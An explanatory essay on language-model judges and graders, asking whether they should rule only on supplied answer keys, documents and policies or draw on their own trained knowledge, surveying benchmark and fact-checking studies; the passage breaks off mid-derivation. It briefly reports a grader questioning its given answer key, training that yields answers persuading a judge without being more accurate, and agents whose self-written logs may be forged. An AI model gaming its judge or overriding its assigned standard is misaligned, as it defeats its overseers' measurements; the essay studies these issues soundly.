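# Keeping AI judges and graders confined to the evidence they are given

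## What a judge is given and what it already knows

A language-model judge is an AI system, of the kind behind chatbots, that evaluates somebody else's output. It reads an exam answer, a summary or a user's message and returns a verdict, a score or a preference. Companies and researchers use judges because human assessment is slow and expensive, and their uses now range from marking benchmark questions to supplying the reward signal that trains new models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as R = P_θ(X, C), where X is what the judge evaluates, C is the context in the prompt (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and R is the result. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, which encode everything the model learned before it received the prompt.

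Most judges receive evidence along with their instructions, such as an answer key, a document, a transcript or a written policy. A verdict can come from this evidence or from knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and a person who sees only the verdict usually can't tell which.

### Four jobs

A judge's simplest job is marking against an answer key. The judge, or grader, receives a question, the key (the reference answer it must treat as correct) and the answer to be marked. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) write in *Judging Against the Reference* that where correctness means agreement with the key, an ideal grader relies on the key and not on its prior knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, includes the prompt for its grader, OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompt contains the question, the response and the correct answer,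 along with instructions to look only at whether the answers match and "do not attempt to solve the problem."

A judge can also check a claim against documents, in which case it is called a verifier. It receives a claim and a set of sentences, and usually labels the claim supported, refuted, or "not enough info." These labels come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Choosing the last label is called abstention, and it means that the evidence does not settle the question. Developers also use this kind of check in training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge checked each claim in long responses against the provided context, and its findings fed into the reward. The developers add that judges become less reliable as the context gets longer, and that they switched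 to rule-based rewards for some long-document tasks.

A reward model often receives less evidence than other judges do. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number representing human preference. It gets no answer key or reference document. Developers train the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952. The formula puts the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88. Training adjusts the model's parameters until preferred responses tend to score higher. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a "generative" reward model, which gets fixed instructions, the user's prompt and two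 responses, writes an explanation, and then names a winner. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to that verdict, so a confident verdict counts for more. In either design, the model can check a date or a dosage in a response only against what it learned in training, unless the prompt includes a document or someone adds reference material.

The remaining job is applying a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take a policy and a piece of content, and return a classification with the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating. Older safety classifiers were not given the policy. They learned from thousands of labelled examples, inferring a rule from what the unsafe ones had in common, so changing the rule meant retraining the classifier.

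*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy judge's task into two steps. The judge first works out what a message is about and how severe it is, then looks up what the policy prescribes for that combination. Under the paper's own policy, the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" falls under violence and hate but at low severity, so it counts as safe. What the model already knows can affect both steps. It may not recognise a new slang word, or it may recognise the content but apply the safety standard from its training instead of the one in the prompt.

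### Priors, overrides and confinement

Researchers call what a model learned in training its parametric knowledge. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes this from contextual knowledge, the information a model is given when it is used.

A judge's prior is the verdict it leans towards before it reads the supplied evidence. The prior often comes from a stored fact, but it can also come from a trained standard. In an example from Alloula and colleagues, a policy classifies alcohol as unsafe and a user's message mentions wine. No fact about wine is in dispute, but the model's long safety training presumably did not treat a question about wine as dangerous.

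If the supplied evidence contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, the judge faces a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, to distinguish it from contradictions between two documents and from inconsistencies within a model's own memory. An override is a verdict that follows that knowledge against the evidence. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports an example in which a version of GPT-4o graded answers to elementary-school reasoning problems, with the correct answer included in the prompt. Without a warning, it questioned the problem instead of marking the answer. The researchers found that the instruction "DO NOT QUESTION THE GROUND TRUTH ANSWER" made a big difference.

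This grader was not confined. A judge is confined if its verdict depends on the supplied evidence and not on its own opinion.

A judge confined to the evidence it is given still needs background knowledge to interpret that evidence. The grader prompt for *Humanity's Last Exam* includes a worked example in which the key and the response are trigonometric expressions that look different, and the grader uses a half-angle identity to show that they are equal. This takes mathematical knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't conflict with the key. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) has a similar example about films. The evidence gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three titles, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To check the claim, a reader has to add up the times and know that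 those three films make up the trilogy.

A judge may use its knowledge to interpret the evidence, but not as a substitute for it. These two uses are sometimes hard to tell apart. Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators, who were supposed to keep world knowledge out of their decisions, that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian," because people can hold two citizenships. That reasoning still relies on world knowledge, since annotators have to know that dual citizenship exists.

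### One note, four claims

A judge can check a statement for faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied text whether or not the text is true, or for factuality, which is agreement with the world whether or not the text contains the fact. Rashkin and colleagues test whether a source supports a statement by asking if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s," where P is the source and s is the statement. They deliberately do not assess factuality, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

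An example adapted from a claim about the rock band Queen in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the standards differ. Suppose two judges receive this note: "Queen is a British rock band that started in London in 1975." The band actually started in 1970. One judge is confined to the note, while the other is knowledgeable and accepts whatever it takes to be true.

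| Claim | True? | Supported by the note? | Confined judge | Knowledgeable judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen started in London | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Freddie Mercury sang for Queen | Yes | No | Does not accept | Accepts |
| Queen started in 1975 | No | Yes | Accepts | Rejects |
| Queen started in Manchester | No | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The judges disagree only about Mercury and 1975. With three labels, the confined judge would abstain on Mercury, because the note doesn't mention him. Three labels can also separate the judges on a false claim about a subject missing from the note. The confined judge would abstain and the knowledgeable judge would refute the claim, but neither would accept it. The table favors the knowledgeable judge in one way, because its entries are based on the model's memory being right. A model that had learned 1975 would accept the wrong year even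 without the note.

Both of the disputed cells occur in practice. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One model correctly added the year 2016 to a summary about a London mayoral election, although the article never gave the year. They call such an addition a factual hallucination, and they found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate it. They themselves welcomed background knowledge that was factual and improved the summary. But over 90 percent of the additions that went beyond the article were wrong. Today's models know far more than those of 2020, so the share of true additions has very likely risen.

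A claim can be false but supported when the evidence is wrong, and answer keys do contain errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports an audit of its public questions, which estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4 percent of them. Some of those experts will be wrong, but probably not all.

### Why a good score can hide the problem

People normally test a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Alloula and colleagues note that on standard benchmarks, strong models often agree with human annotators as closely as the annotators agree with one another. But in most items on such tests, as in the London and Manchester rows, the evidence and the judge's memory support the same verdict, so a judge can get them right without reading the evidence.

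Data from Lee and colleagues give a rough estimate of how well a judge could grade without looking at the answer key. They asked thirteen models 1,000 science questions from the SciQ dataset and counted how often each model's answer differed from the key. The counts ranged from 20 to 110. A model that ignored the key and graded against its own answers would therefore give the right grade on at least 89 percent of the questions, and the model with 20 disagreements would do so on at least 98 percent. A grader that used the key but made occasional mistakes would score about the same.

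When a judge's memory agrees with the evidence it is given, a correct answer doesn't show which one it used, and how often they agree depends on the material. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared what three open models answered from memory with what the documents contained. The two conflicted in 14 to 33 percent of cases on the trivia sets TriviaQA and SearchQA, and in 78 to 82 percent on NewsQA, which has questions about particular news stories. A high score on NewsQA would be decent evidence that a model reads the documents, but weaker evidence that it can set aside something it knows well, because its unaided answer about an obscure news story is mostly a guess. The largest of the three models had the fewest conflicts on every dataset in the study. If that pattern has continued, ordinary accuracy is now weaker evidence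 that a judge reads what it is given than it was for older models.

Policy judges have a similar problem. Alloula and colleagues point out that most evaluation schemes match what models already learned in training, for example that clear responses are better and that requests inciting harm are unsafe. When a judge gets these right, nobody can tell whether it followed the instructions or would have given the same verdict without them.

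### Replace, remove, withhold

Researchers get around this by tampering with the evidence and watching the verdict. They have three basic ways of doing it.

One test is to replace the evidence with something that contradicts it. If a researcher changes London to Leeds in a note about where Queen started, a confined judge must stop accepting the claim that the band started in London. For graders, Lee and colleagues replace the answer key with a wrong answer and have the grader mark two responses, one that matches the new key and one that matches the original. A grader that works purely from memory, and whose memory agrees with the original key, would score 100 percent before the swap and zero after it, because it would reject the response that matches the new key and accept the other. For a policy judge, the researcher rewrites the policy and counts how many verdicts flip. The count alone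 proves little because the judge might flip the wrong verdicts, so Alloula and colleagues also score the new verdicts against the new policy.

Removing the evidence catches a different failure. If the sentence about London is deleted and the rest of the document is left alone, a verifier that had labelled the claim supported should now abstain. Nothing in the remaining text contradicts the model's memory, so even a judge that follows every contrary text could fail by filling the gap from memory. Deng and colleagues based their evaluation on this idea. They delete the sentences that the verifier itself cited, ask again, and repeat. They acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that documents often support a claim in more than one place, so a verifier that keeps its verdict may have found another supporting sentence.

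The last way is to withhold the evidence. The judge sees only the claim, and the researcher counts how often it is right. This gives a baseline for the test, and only a score above it can be credited to using the evidence. A high baseline doesn't show that the judge ignores evidence when it has some, and success without evidence doesn't always come from memory. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that classifiers shown only the claims in FEVER did about as well as leading systems that had the evidence, because the wording of the claims gave away the labels. Thorne and colleagues had noticed in their trials that most annotators struggled to negate a sentence other than by adding "not," and a habit like that could well produce such clues.

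### Where the two views part

People disagree about whether a judge should rule only on the supplied evidence or use its own knowledge when it knows better, especially when the evidence is mistaken. A grader that rejects a wrong answer key protects the truth, but it also substitutes its own opinion for the comparison it was asked to make. People also disagree about how often judges override the evidence, and how much that depends on the model and how well it knows the subject. Another question is whether better prompts or further training can stop judges from overriding the evidence without harming their ability to read.

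The hardest question concerns scalable oversight, the search for ways for people or weaker models to supervise more knowledgeable or capable systems. A person supervising such a system can't easily check a verdict that rests on the judge's private knowledge. If the judge uses only the evidence it is given, the person can read the same evidence, but the verdict can only be as good as that evidence.

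## The case for ruling on the supplied evidence alone

People who want judges confined to the supplied evidence don't usually claim that it is right. Lee and colleagues' ideal grader follows the answer key only because the test defines correctness as agreement with the key. If a researcher changes the key for a question about goalkeepers from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, Lehmann becomes the correct answer, even if the grader is sure the real answer is Buffon.

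Deng and colleagues hold verifiers to a similar standard. If the sentences a verifier cited are removed, it should abstain immediately, even when the claim is true, because the remaining text no longer supports the claim.

### Authority over the standard

A judge works on behalf of someone who has chosen the standard. A teacher who gives an assistant a marking scheme expects the assistant to apply it, even on questions where the assistant would have written it differently.

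An answer key can also differ from a model's beliefs for good reasons. Lee and colleagues point out that accepted answers vary between regions, and that some datasets use false answers on purpose. A grader that "corrects" such a key spoils the test. The designer can tell whether a surprising key is an error or a deliberate choice, but the grader usually can't tell from the prompt. This is probably the best reason to leave the decision to the designer.

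The argument is weaker when the key contains a slip. Someone who types 1957 instead of 1975 has authority over what counts as correct, but didn't mean to make 1957 the right answer. Such cases aren't rare, given that experts disagree with an estimated 15 percent of the public keys in *Humanity's Last Exam*. The grader could mark by the key and add a note that the key looks wrong. The designer then keeps control of the standard and, if somebody reads the notes, learns about the problem.

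### Facts that change

A model's stored knowledge ends at some point in its training. Deng and colleagues warn that this knowledge can be out of date and can include errors from the training data. A verifier that relies on this knowledge over a recent document may therefore reject accurate news.

But documents go out of date too. Lee and colleagues note that a dataset's answers stay as they were when it was created. The evidence in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset from 2018, comes from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. A model trained in 2026 will have more recent information than that copy about who holds many offices and records. By itself, the argument from changing facts supports relying on whichever source is newer, which is sometimes the judge.

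Supplied evidence is also easier to maintain than a model's memory. A person can read the date on a document and swap in a newer one. It's much harder to find out how old a particular fact in a model's memory is, or to change it without affecting anything else.

Confinement also doesn't help when the evidence contradicts itself. Thorne and colleagues, who built FEVER, found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd. A judge confined to those two pages has no basis for choosing between them, and none of FEVER's three labels means "the sources disagree."

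### Verdicts that people can check

If a judge quotes the sentence its verdict rests on, a reader can check the verdict without trusting the judge or knowing the subject, but a verdict from memory gives the reader nothing to check. Deng and colleagues say this matters most in high-stakes fields such as public health and law.

Thorne and colleagues built this requirement into FEVER's scoring. A system gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns correct evidence. Their best system in 2018 scored 50.91 percent on labels alone and 31.87 percent when correct evidence was also required. The gap makes the system look somewhat worse than it was, because in about 22 percent of the 961 errors they checked by hand, it had retrieved evidence that the annotators had missed.

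A citation doesn't prove that the judge used the cited sentence. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a small Llama 3 model accepted a claim and cited the first sentence of a document, which supported it. After they deleted that sentence, the model kept its verdict and cited the seventh sentence, which didn't support the claim. An auditor would have caught the bad citation in the second verdict but passed the first, even though the model apparently would have accepted the claim without the sentence it cited.

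An audit of this kind can therefore show that a verdict is justified, which is enough for many purposes. But to find out whether the judge would have noticed if the document had said something else, someone has to change the document.

### What the score measures

A benchmark score should have a definite meaning, such as that a model's answers match the key on 80 of 100 questions. Suppose the grader disagrees with the key on ten of the 100 questions and marks those against its own answers. If the model matched the key on six of those ten and gave the grader's preferred answer on three, the grader will report a score of 80 − 6 + 3, or 77.

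That number measures how often the model agrees with the grader, which nobody asked the grader to measure. A grader with different beliefs would report a different number for the same answers, and a model that shares the grader's mistakes would score higher because of them. If the grader is right about all ten questions, 77 is closer to the truth than 80, but someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the grader was right.

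Rashkin and colleagues report a measurement that seems to work as intended. They asked people to rate the answers that two sizes of the language model T5 gave to conversational questions. The raters found 87 to 88 percent of the understandable answers fully supported by the source document when the models had it, and 22 to 25 percent when they didn't. The difference would probably have been smaller if the raters had also accepted answers they happened to know were true.

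Under this strict standard, even true answers written by people can fail. One human reference answer said that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. That's true, but the answer failed because the passage doesn't give the year. Only 54 percent of the understandable reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles passed. Those summaries came from highlights written by journalists, who sometimes relied on a photo or headline, or on what sports fans already knew about the league table.

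These raters measured whether a text was faithful to its source, and their scores are a poor guide to whether it was a good summary. The measurement argument is a reason to keep a judge to the question its score is meant to answer, but it doesn't show that faithfulness was the right question.

### Rules for human raters

The idea of confining judges to the supplied evidence is older than language-model judges. Human annotators also have outside knowledge, and dataset builders have had to tell them how to handle it.

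The FEVER guidelines told annotators to apply common-sense reasoning to the evidence but to "avoid applying your own world-knowledge." Annotators had to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them stronger reason to believe or disbelieve the claim and, if they weren't certain, what further information they would need.

The annotators could get that information from what Thorne and colleagues call a dictionary, which held sentences from linked Wikipedia pages, and they could add other pages to it. One claim in the guidelines is "John McCain is a conservative." According to McCain's page, he was the Republican nominee for president in 2008. Most American annotators would already know that the Republican Party is conservative, but they still had to find and add a sentence that describes its ideology as American conservatism.

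Under other rules, annotators didn't have to judge whether the evidence was true. Thorne and colleagues told the people writing claims from Wikipedia sentences that some of the sentences might be inaccurate, and that "it is not your job to fact check the information." They also avoided the labels "true" and "false," because they didn't consider Wikipedia the only source worth consulting. They did let annotators use world knowledge for one task, inventing altered versions of the claims.

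The annotators later added rulings on cases that kept coming up:

- Someone who has won five Academy Awards has won three.
- A page that calls a person an actor doesn't refute the claim that the person is a lawyer, because lists of jobs may be incomplete.
- "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" can be refuted, because he was dead by then.
- To refute the claim that someone appeared in a film, an annotator needs to know that the person was born after its release, or made their acting debut at least a few years after it.

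The first of these is arithmetic, but the last depends on how the film business works. The annotators seem to have settled such points more by agreeing on a convention than by applying a general distinction between common sense and world knowledge. Five annotators each labeled a sample of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement will have come from the separate job of finding the evidence.

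Rashkin and colleagues also told their raters to ignore whether the source was correct, and were in some ways stricter. An answer failed if any detail went beyond the source, so "late 1904" was not acceptable when the document said only that the New York subway opened in 1904. The raters also had to decide whether they understood an answer before they saw the source, because the researchers had found that hiding the source made raters stricter.

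The raters were supposed to flag any item that needed expert knowledge and move on. The guidelines give the example of a question about the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions in cells, with a table of enzymes and substrates as the source. Confining raters to that table isn't useful if they don't know enough chemistry to understand it.

Even so, Rashkin and colleagues concede that raters "inevitably" draw on their own knowledge as the material becomes more complex, which makes the ratings noisy. One question was about a charity that the singer John Mayer works for, and the sentence about the charity called its founder only "mayer." The annotators accepted the answer as supported, but two of the paper's authors, who rated it as experts, did not.

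### Does reading need background knowledge?

This concession leads to the deepest objection to confinement. If nobody can read a text without background knowledge, a judge can't rule on the text alone, and the instruction to use common sense but not world knowledge may be incoherent.

Computational linguists argued about this well before FEVER, over a task called recognizing textual entailment, in which a system must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a text. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) contrasts two standards. In linguistics, one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation where the first is. The guidelines for the first public challenge were looser and accepted inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)."

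In their 2005 response, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch preferred the term "textual inference" because many of the examples also relied on world knowledge or on implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. In a passage that Poliak quotes, they say that nobody can hold a language system responsible for knowing what goes on in the world, but that it has to handle textual inferences before anyone can claim that it understands language. That is a reason to test the two abilities separately.

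Manning also objected to the word "entailment," according to Poliak, but wanted to allow more knowledge. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk at Stanford, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, using whatever common-sense knowledge is necessary. On this view, a system that lacks the necessary knowledge has failed at the task, even if the text didn't supply that knowledge.

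*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives an example that supports Manning. Almost everyone would infer from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France. But the second claim doesn't follow logically from the first, because Paris could become part of another country, and a reader who thought that Paris was in Italy could believe the first and not the second. A verifier that accepted only logical consequences would have to abstain here and on a great many other ordinary claims, so few people would have a use for it.

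Korman and colleagues, however, don't let readers draw on everything they know. Their final definition of entailment requires that the inference start from what the text asserts and that the reader would be justified in drawing it. They started from a widely used definition, on which a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is probably true. On that definition, "Lions are dangerous" would entail "I am reading something right now," because anyone who reads the first sentence can infer the second.

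Annotators for one of the later entailment challenges made a similar distinction. In an example that Poliak reproduces, the text describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. The hypothesis is true, and many readers know it, but they labeled it "not entailed" because the text gives no reason to believe it.

The objection therefore applies to a judge with no background knowledge, which nobody could build or would want. It is much weaker against the standard Lee, Deng and their colleagues ask for, that the verdict change when the evidence does. A judge can use background knowledge to meet that standard. If the text is changed to put the Algerians in Turin instead of Paris, a judge that knows where both cities are can tell that the text no longer supports the claim about France.

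### Colin Firth's star sign

An example in the FEVER guidelines can be used to separate the two kinds of knowledge. The evidence refutes the claim "Colin Firth is a Gemini" because Firth's page gives his birth date as 10 September 1960, and the page on Gemini says the sun is in that sign between 21 May and 21 June.

To reach this verdict, a judge has to know that September doesn't fall between May and June and that a person's star sign depends on their date of birth. It may also remember when Firth was born. All of this knowledge supports the same verdict, so we can't tell from the verdict which parts the judge used.

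Now suppose someone changes the birth date in the evidence to 10 June 1960. A judge that applies its knowledge of the calendar and astrology to the new date will correctly reach the opposite verdict. A judge that relies on its memory of Firth's real birthday will still give the old one. The verdict changes with the evidence only if the judge uses its knowledge to read that evidence rather than to decide the question.

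The dates of Gemini are harder to classify. If they weren't in the evidence and the judge supplied them from memory, its verdict would still change with Firth's birth date, so this test would count the judge as only reading. But Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to add the page on Gemini as evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people differ in their entailment judgments, let annotators look up any term they didn't know. Under that rule, the dates could be treated as part of the definition of "Gemini".

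Both rules lead to the same verdict on Firth. The difference would matter if the supplied page gave the wrong dates for Gemini, because a judge that kept to its own definition would then override the evidence. So whether using a piece of knowledge overrides the evidence depends on what the judge has been given.

Where the evidence addresses a point, it's fairly clear that the judge should follow it. The judge also clearly shouldn't supply Firth's birthday if the evidence omits it, because that is the fact in question. It's less clear what to do about general facts that the evidence relies on but doesn't state, and somebody has to decide which of them a judge may supply. The FEVER dictionary suggests a sensible condition: the judge should write down any such fact it uses, so that a person can check it too.

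## The case for judges that use what they know

People who write answer keys and documents make mistakes, and a model that has read much of the internet will often detect them. Some critics of confinement therefore want a judge to weigh the supplied evidence against its own knowledge, and to rule against the evidence when it is probably wrong. A more radical view is that a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones comes mainly from what the model learned in training, with the key or document as a useful aid.

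### How often keys are wrong

Even benchmarks written by experts contain many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and models check all 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and set aside 689 that they couldn't settle. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which a grader doesn't normally see, so these counts don't show that most of the answer keys are wrong. But when an answer did have a defect, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that dealt with errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems, but it doesn't give a separate count for errors in the answers.

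*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) gives an error rate for answer keys alone. One of the benchmarks it audits, RuleArena Tax, supplies a rule that a certain amount can't fall below zero, but the program that generated the answer key left the rule out. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers, so 9 percent of the keys were wrong by the benchmark's own rules. A judge that had the rule in its prompt could catch these errors without knowing anything else about tax.

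For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 98 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* on which the grader had marked every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. The reviewers blamed the question or the answer key in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. One answer key contained the right expression but a mistake in the final arithmetic. These counts are slightly less reliable than they look, because the reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review of each question, and when two people reviewed the same question, they chose the same label in only 60 of 84 cases.

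Sometimes it's unclear whether a key is wrong. One question that Zhai and colleagues revised is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The solver has to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware does the two calculations, and the revised answer is exactly 1. The revised answer is right in theory, but the original author had evidently considered the hardware and chosen the answer deliberately. A grader that overrode this key would have been taking sides in a dispute over what the question meant.

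### Keys that leave out right answers

Even a correct key can mislead a grader, because it omits some right answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts behind 400 answers to open-ended questions, which the dataset had marked right or wrong by comparing them with its key. They estimate that about 30 percent of the answers marked wrong were right, while only about 4 percent of those marked right were wrong.

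They designed a grader, FactForm, around that difference. A language model first searches Wikipedia and writes a short note of the relevant facts. It sees only the question at this stage, so the answer can't influence the search. An answer that matches the key normally gets full marks. If the answer doesn't match, the judge goes by the note, and uses its own knowledge only if the note doesn't settle the matter. An answer it accepts on its own knowledge gets 0.75 rather than 1. A program makes further adjustments, including a heavy penalty for a false statement about what the question asked.

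Feng and colleagues measured each grader's error on right answers and on wrong ones, and averaged the two. FactForm's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best grader that saw only the key. FactForm rejected far fewer right answers than that grader but accepted somewhat more wrong ones.

The Wikipedia note probably explains much of this result. In earlier tests on 26 right answers that the dataset had marked wrong, judges with only the key gave average scores around 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave between 0.65 and 0.78. This supports giving judges more evidence at least as much as it supports letting them rely on memory.

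*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also concludes that a reference answer helps when only one answer is acceptable but does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers. When given a reference summary, a judge flagged more of the correct sentences in other summaries as errors. The effect was small, and whether it was statistically significant depended on the scoring method.

### Evidence from an interested party

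A confined judge also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the evidence. If a verifier checks a company's claims against the company's own brochure, it will approve any claim the brochure makes. The same goes for a judge that grades an AI agent on a log the agent wrote. A judge with outside knowledge could at least reject a brochure's claim that a pill cures every cancer.

This is a real advantage, but it only covers what the model learned in training. Someone who forges a log will make up details of specific events that the training didn't cover, so the judge can't use it to check them.

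Judges that rely on their own knowledge can also be manipulated by the answers they grade. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied training a model against its own verdicts without a reference answer. This method assumes that the model's verdicts track whether answers are correct. Zhou found that this assumption fails, and that training can produce answers that persuade the judge without being more accurate.

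### Judges grade best what they can answer

There is good experimental support for one part of the radical view, that judging takes knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) worked with financial professionals to create BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with long reference answers. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects the year's financial statements. Each question took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench, and had six models answer all 200, for a total of 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response, and the researchers dropped the 14 percent on which the markers reached no clear verdict.

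Five of the six models then acted as judges. Because they had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare how well each model judged questions it had got right and questions it had got wrong. The table shows how closely three of them agreed with the human experts when picking the correct response out of two, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No key | Its own answer as key | Expert's key |
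|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without an answer key, GPT-4o judged well on questions it could answer and poorly on the rest. Phi-4 was no better than chance on questions it had got wrong. Writing out an answer first helped the judges only when they knew the answer, and when they didn't, it seems to have made GPT-4o worse.

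The last column is a problem for the radical view. An expert's key made up for most of what the judges didn't know, and it also helped on questions they could answer. With a key, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

These are old models, and current ones would presumably answer many more of the questions. But people still need to grade work at the edge of what the best models can do, and there the judge may have no more knowledge than the model it is judging. Researchers can use a few trustworthy labels to correct the biases in many of a judge's verdicts. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* shows mathematically that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of trustworthy labels they need by more than half.

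A wrong answer key can be worse for a judge than no key at all. Krumdick and colleagues also tested judges with keys that people had edited to reach a wrong final answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a correct key, 0.46 with no key and 0.21 with the altered one. A key taken from a different question did no harm, at 0.50. The danger comes from wrong keys that look right, and models often write them. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench questions.

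A judge that followed the altered keys would mark nearly every response wrong, and a judge that gives every response the same mark scores 0 on kappa, so the drop to 0.21 isn't a failure of confinement. When these judges accepted a response despite an altered key, it was mostly because they had reasoned badly, for example by claiming that the response agreed with the key when it didn't. Less often, a judge identified the error in the key, overruled the key and gave the right grade, which is what critics of confinement want.

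### Judges with no key

Many judges are never given a reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested such judges in three languages and found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference answer to the prompt changed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also marked, the changes generally brought the judges' verdicts closer to the human ones.

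*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 14 models that judged feedback on faulty computer programs. The judges often accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback, so their approval was very weak evidence that the feedback was valid.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also compares a judge's performance on 500 pairs with and without help. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 from memory, 0.852 with relevant knowledge in the prompt and 0.919 with the reference answer. The score with the reference answer is higher partly because correct answers repeat the reference and are easy to recognise.

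### Checking facts from memory

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case for using a model's own knowledge. Most fact-checking systems search for documents and then ask a model whether the documents support the claim. The researchers object that this favors the retrieved text over facts the model already knows, that it takes longer, and that irrelevant search results can lead to a wrong verdict. Their verifier sees only the claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris," and scores how likely it is to be true.

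Their method, INTRA, uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the claim, instead of prompting the model for a verdict. At each of the middle layers, a simple classifier turns the activations into a probability that the claim is true, and a weighted sum combines these probabilities into one score. The researchers trained INTRA on part of one dataset and tested it on nine, which included claims about obscure subjects and claims in 25 languages.

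The scores are ROC-AUC, the chance, in percent, that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing gives 50. Averaged over three small open models, INTRA scored 73.3. Asking the same models for a verdict scored 72.0 without a search and 77.5 with Google results in the prompt. On Llama 3.1, one of the three, INTRA tied with search at 77.7 while using about a twentieth of the computing time.

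GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 84.0 from memory, better than the small models did with search. This suggests that a model that knows a lot can do better than a weaker model that looks things up. But the researchers didn't test GPT-4.1 with search, so we don't know how much documents would have helped it. They also propose using scores like INTRA's as a reward in training.

### When overriding pays

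If all we want from a judge is true verdicts, we can calculate whether it should override the evidence. Only those items matter where the evidence disagrees with the judge's belief (the verdict it would give from memory) and exactly one of the two is right. Let d be the share of these items in which the evidence is right. Let p be how often the judge keeps its belief when the evidence is wrong, and q how often it keeps its belief when the evidence is right. A good judge has a high p and a low q.

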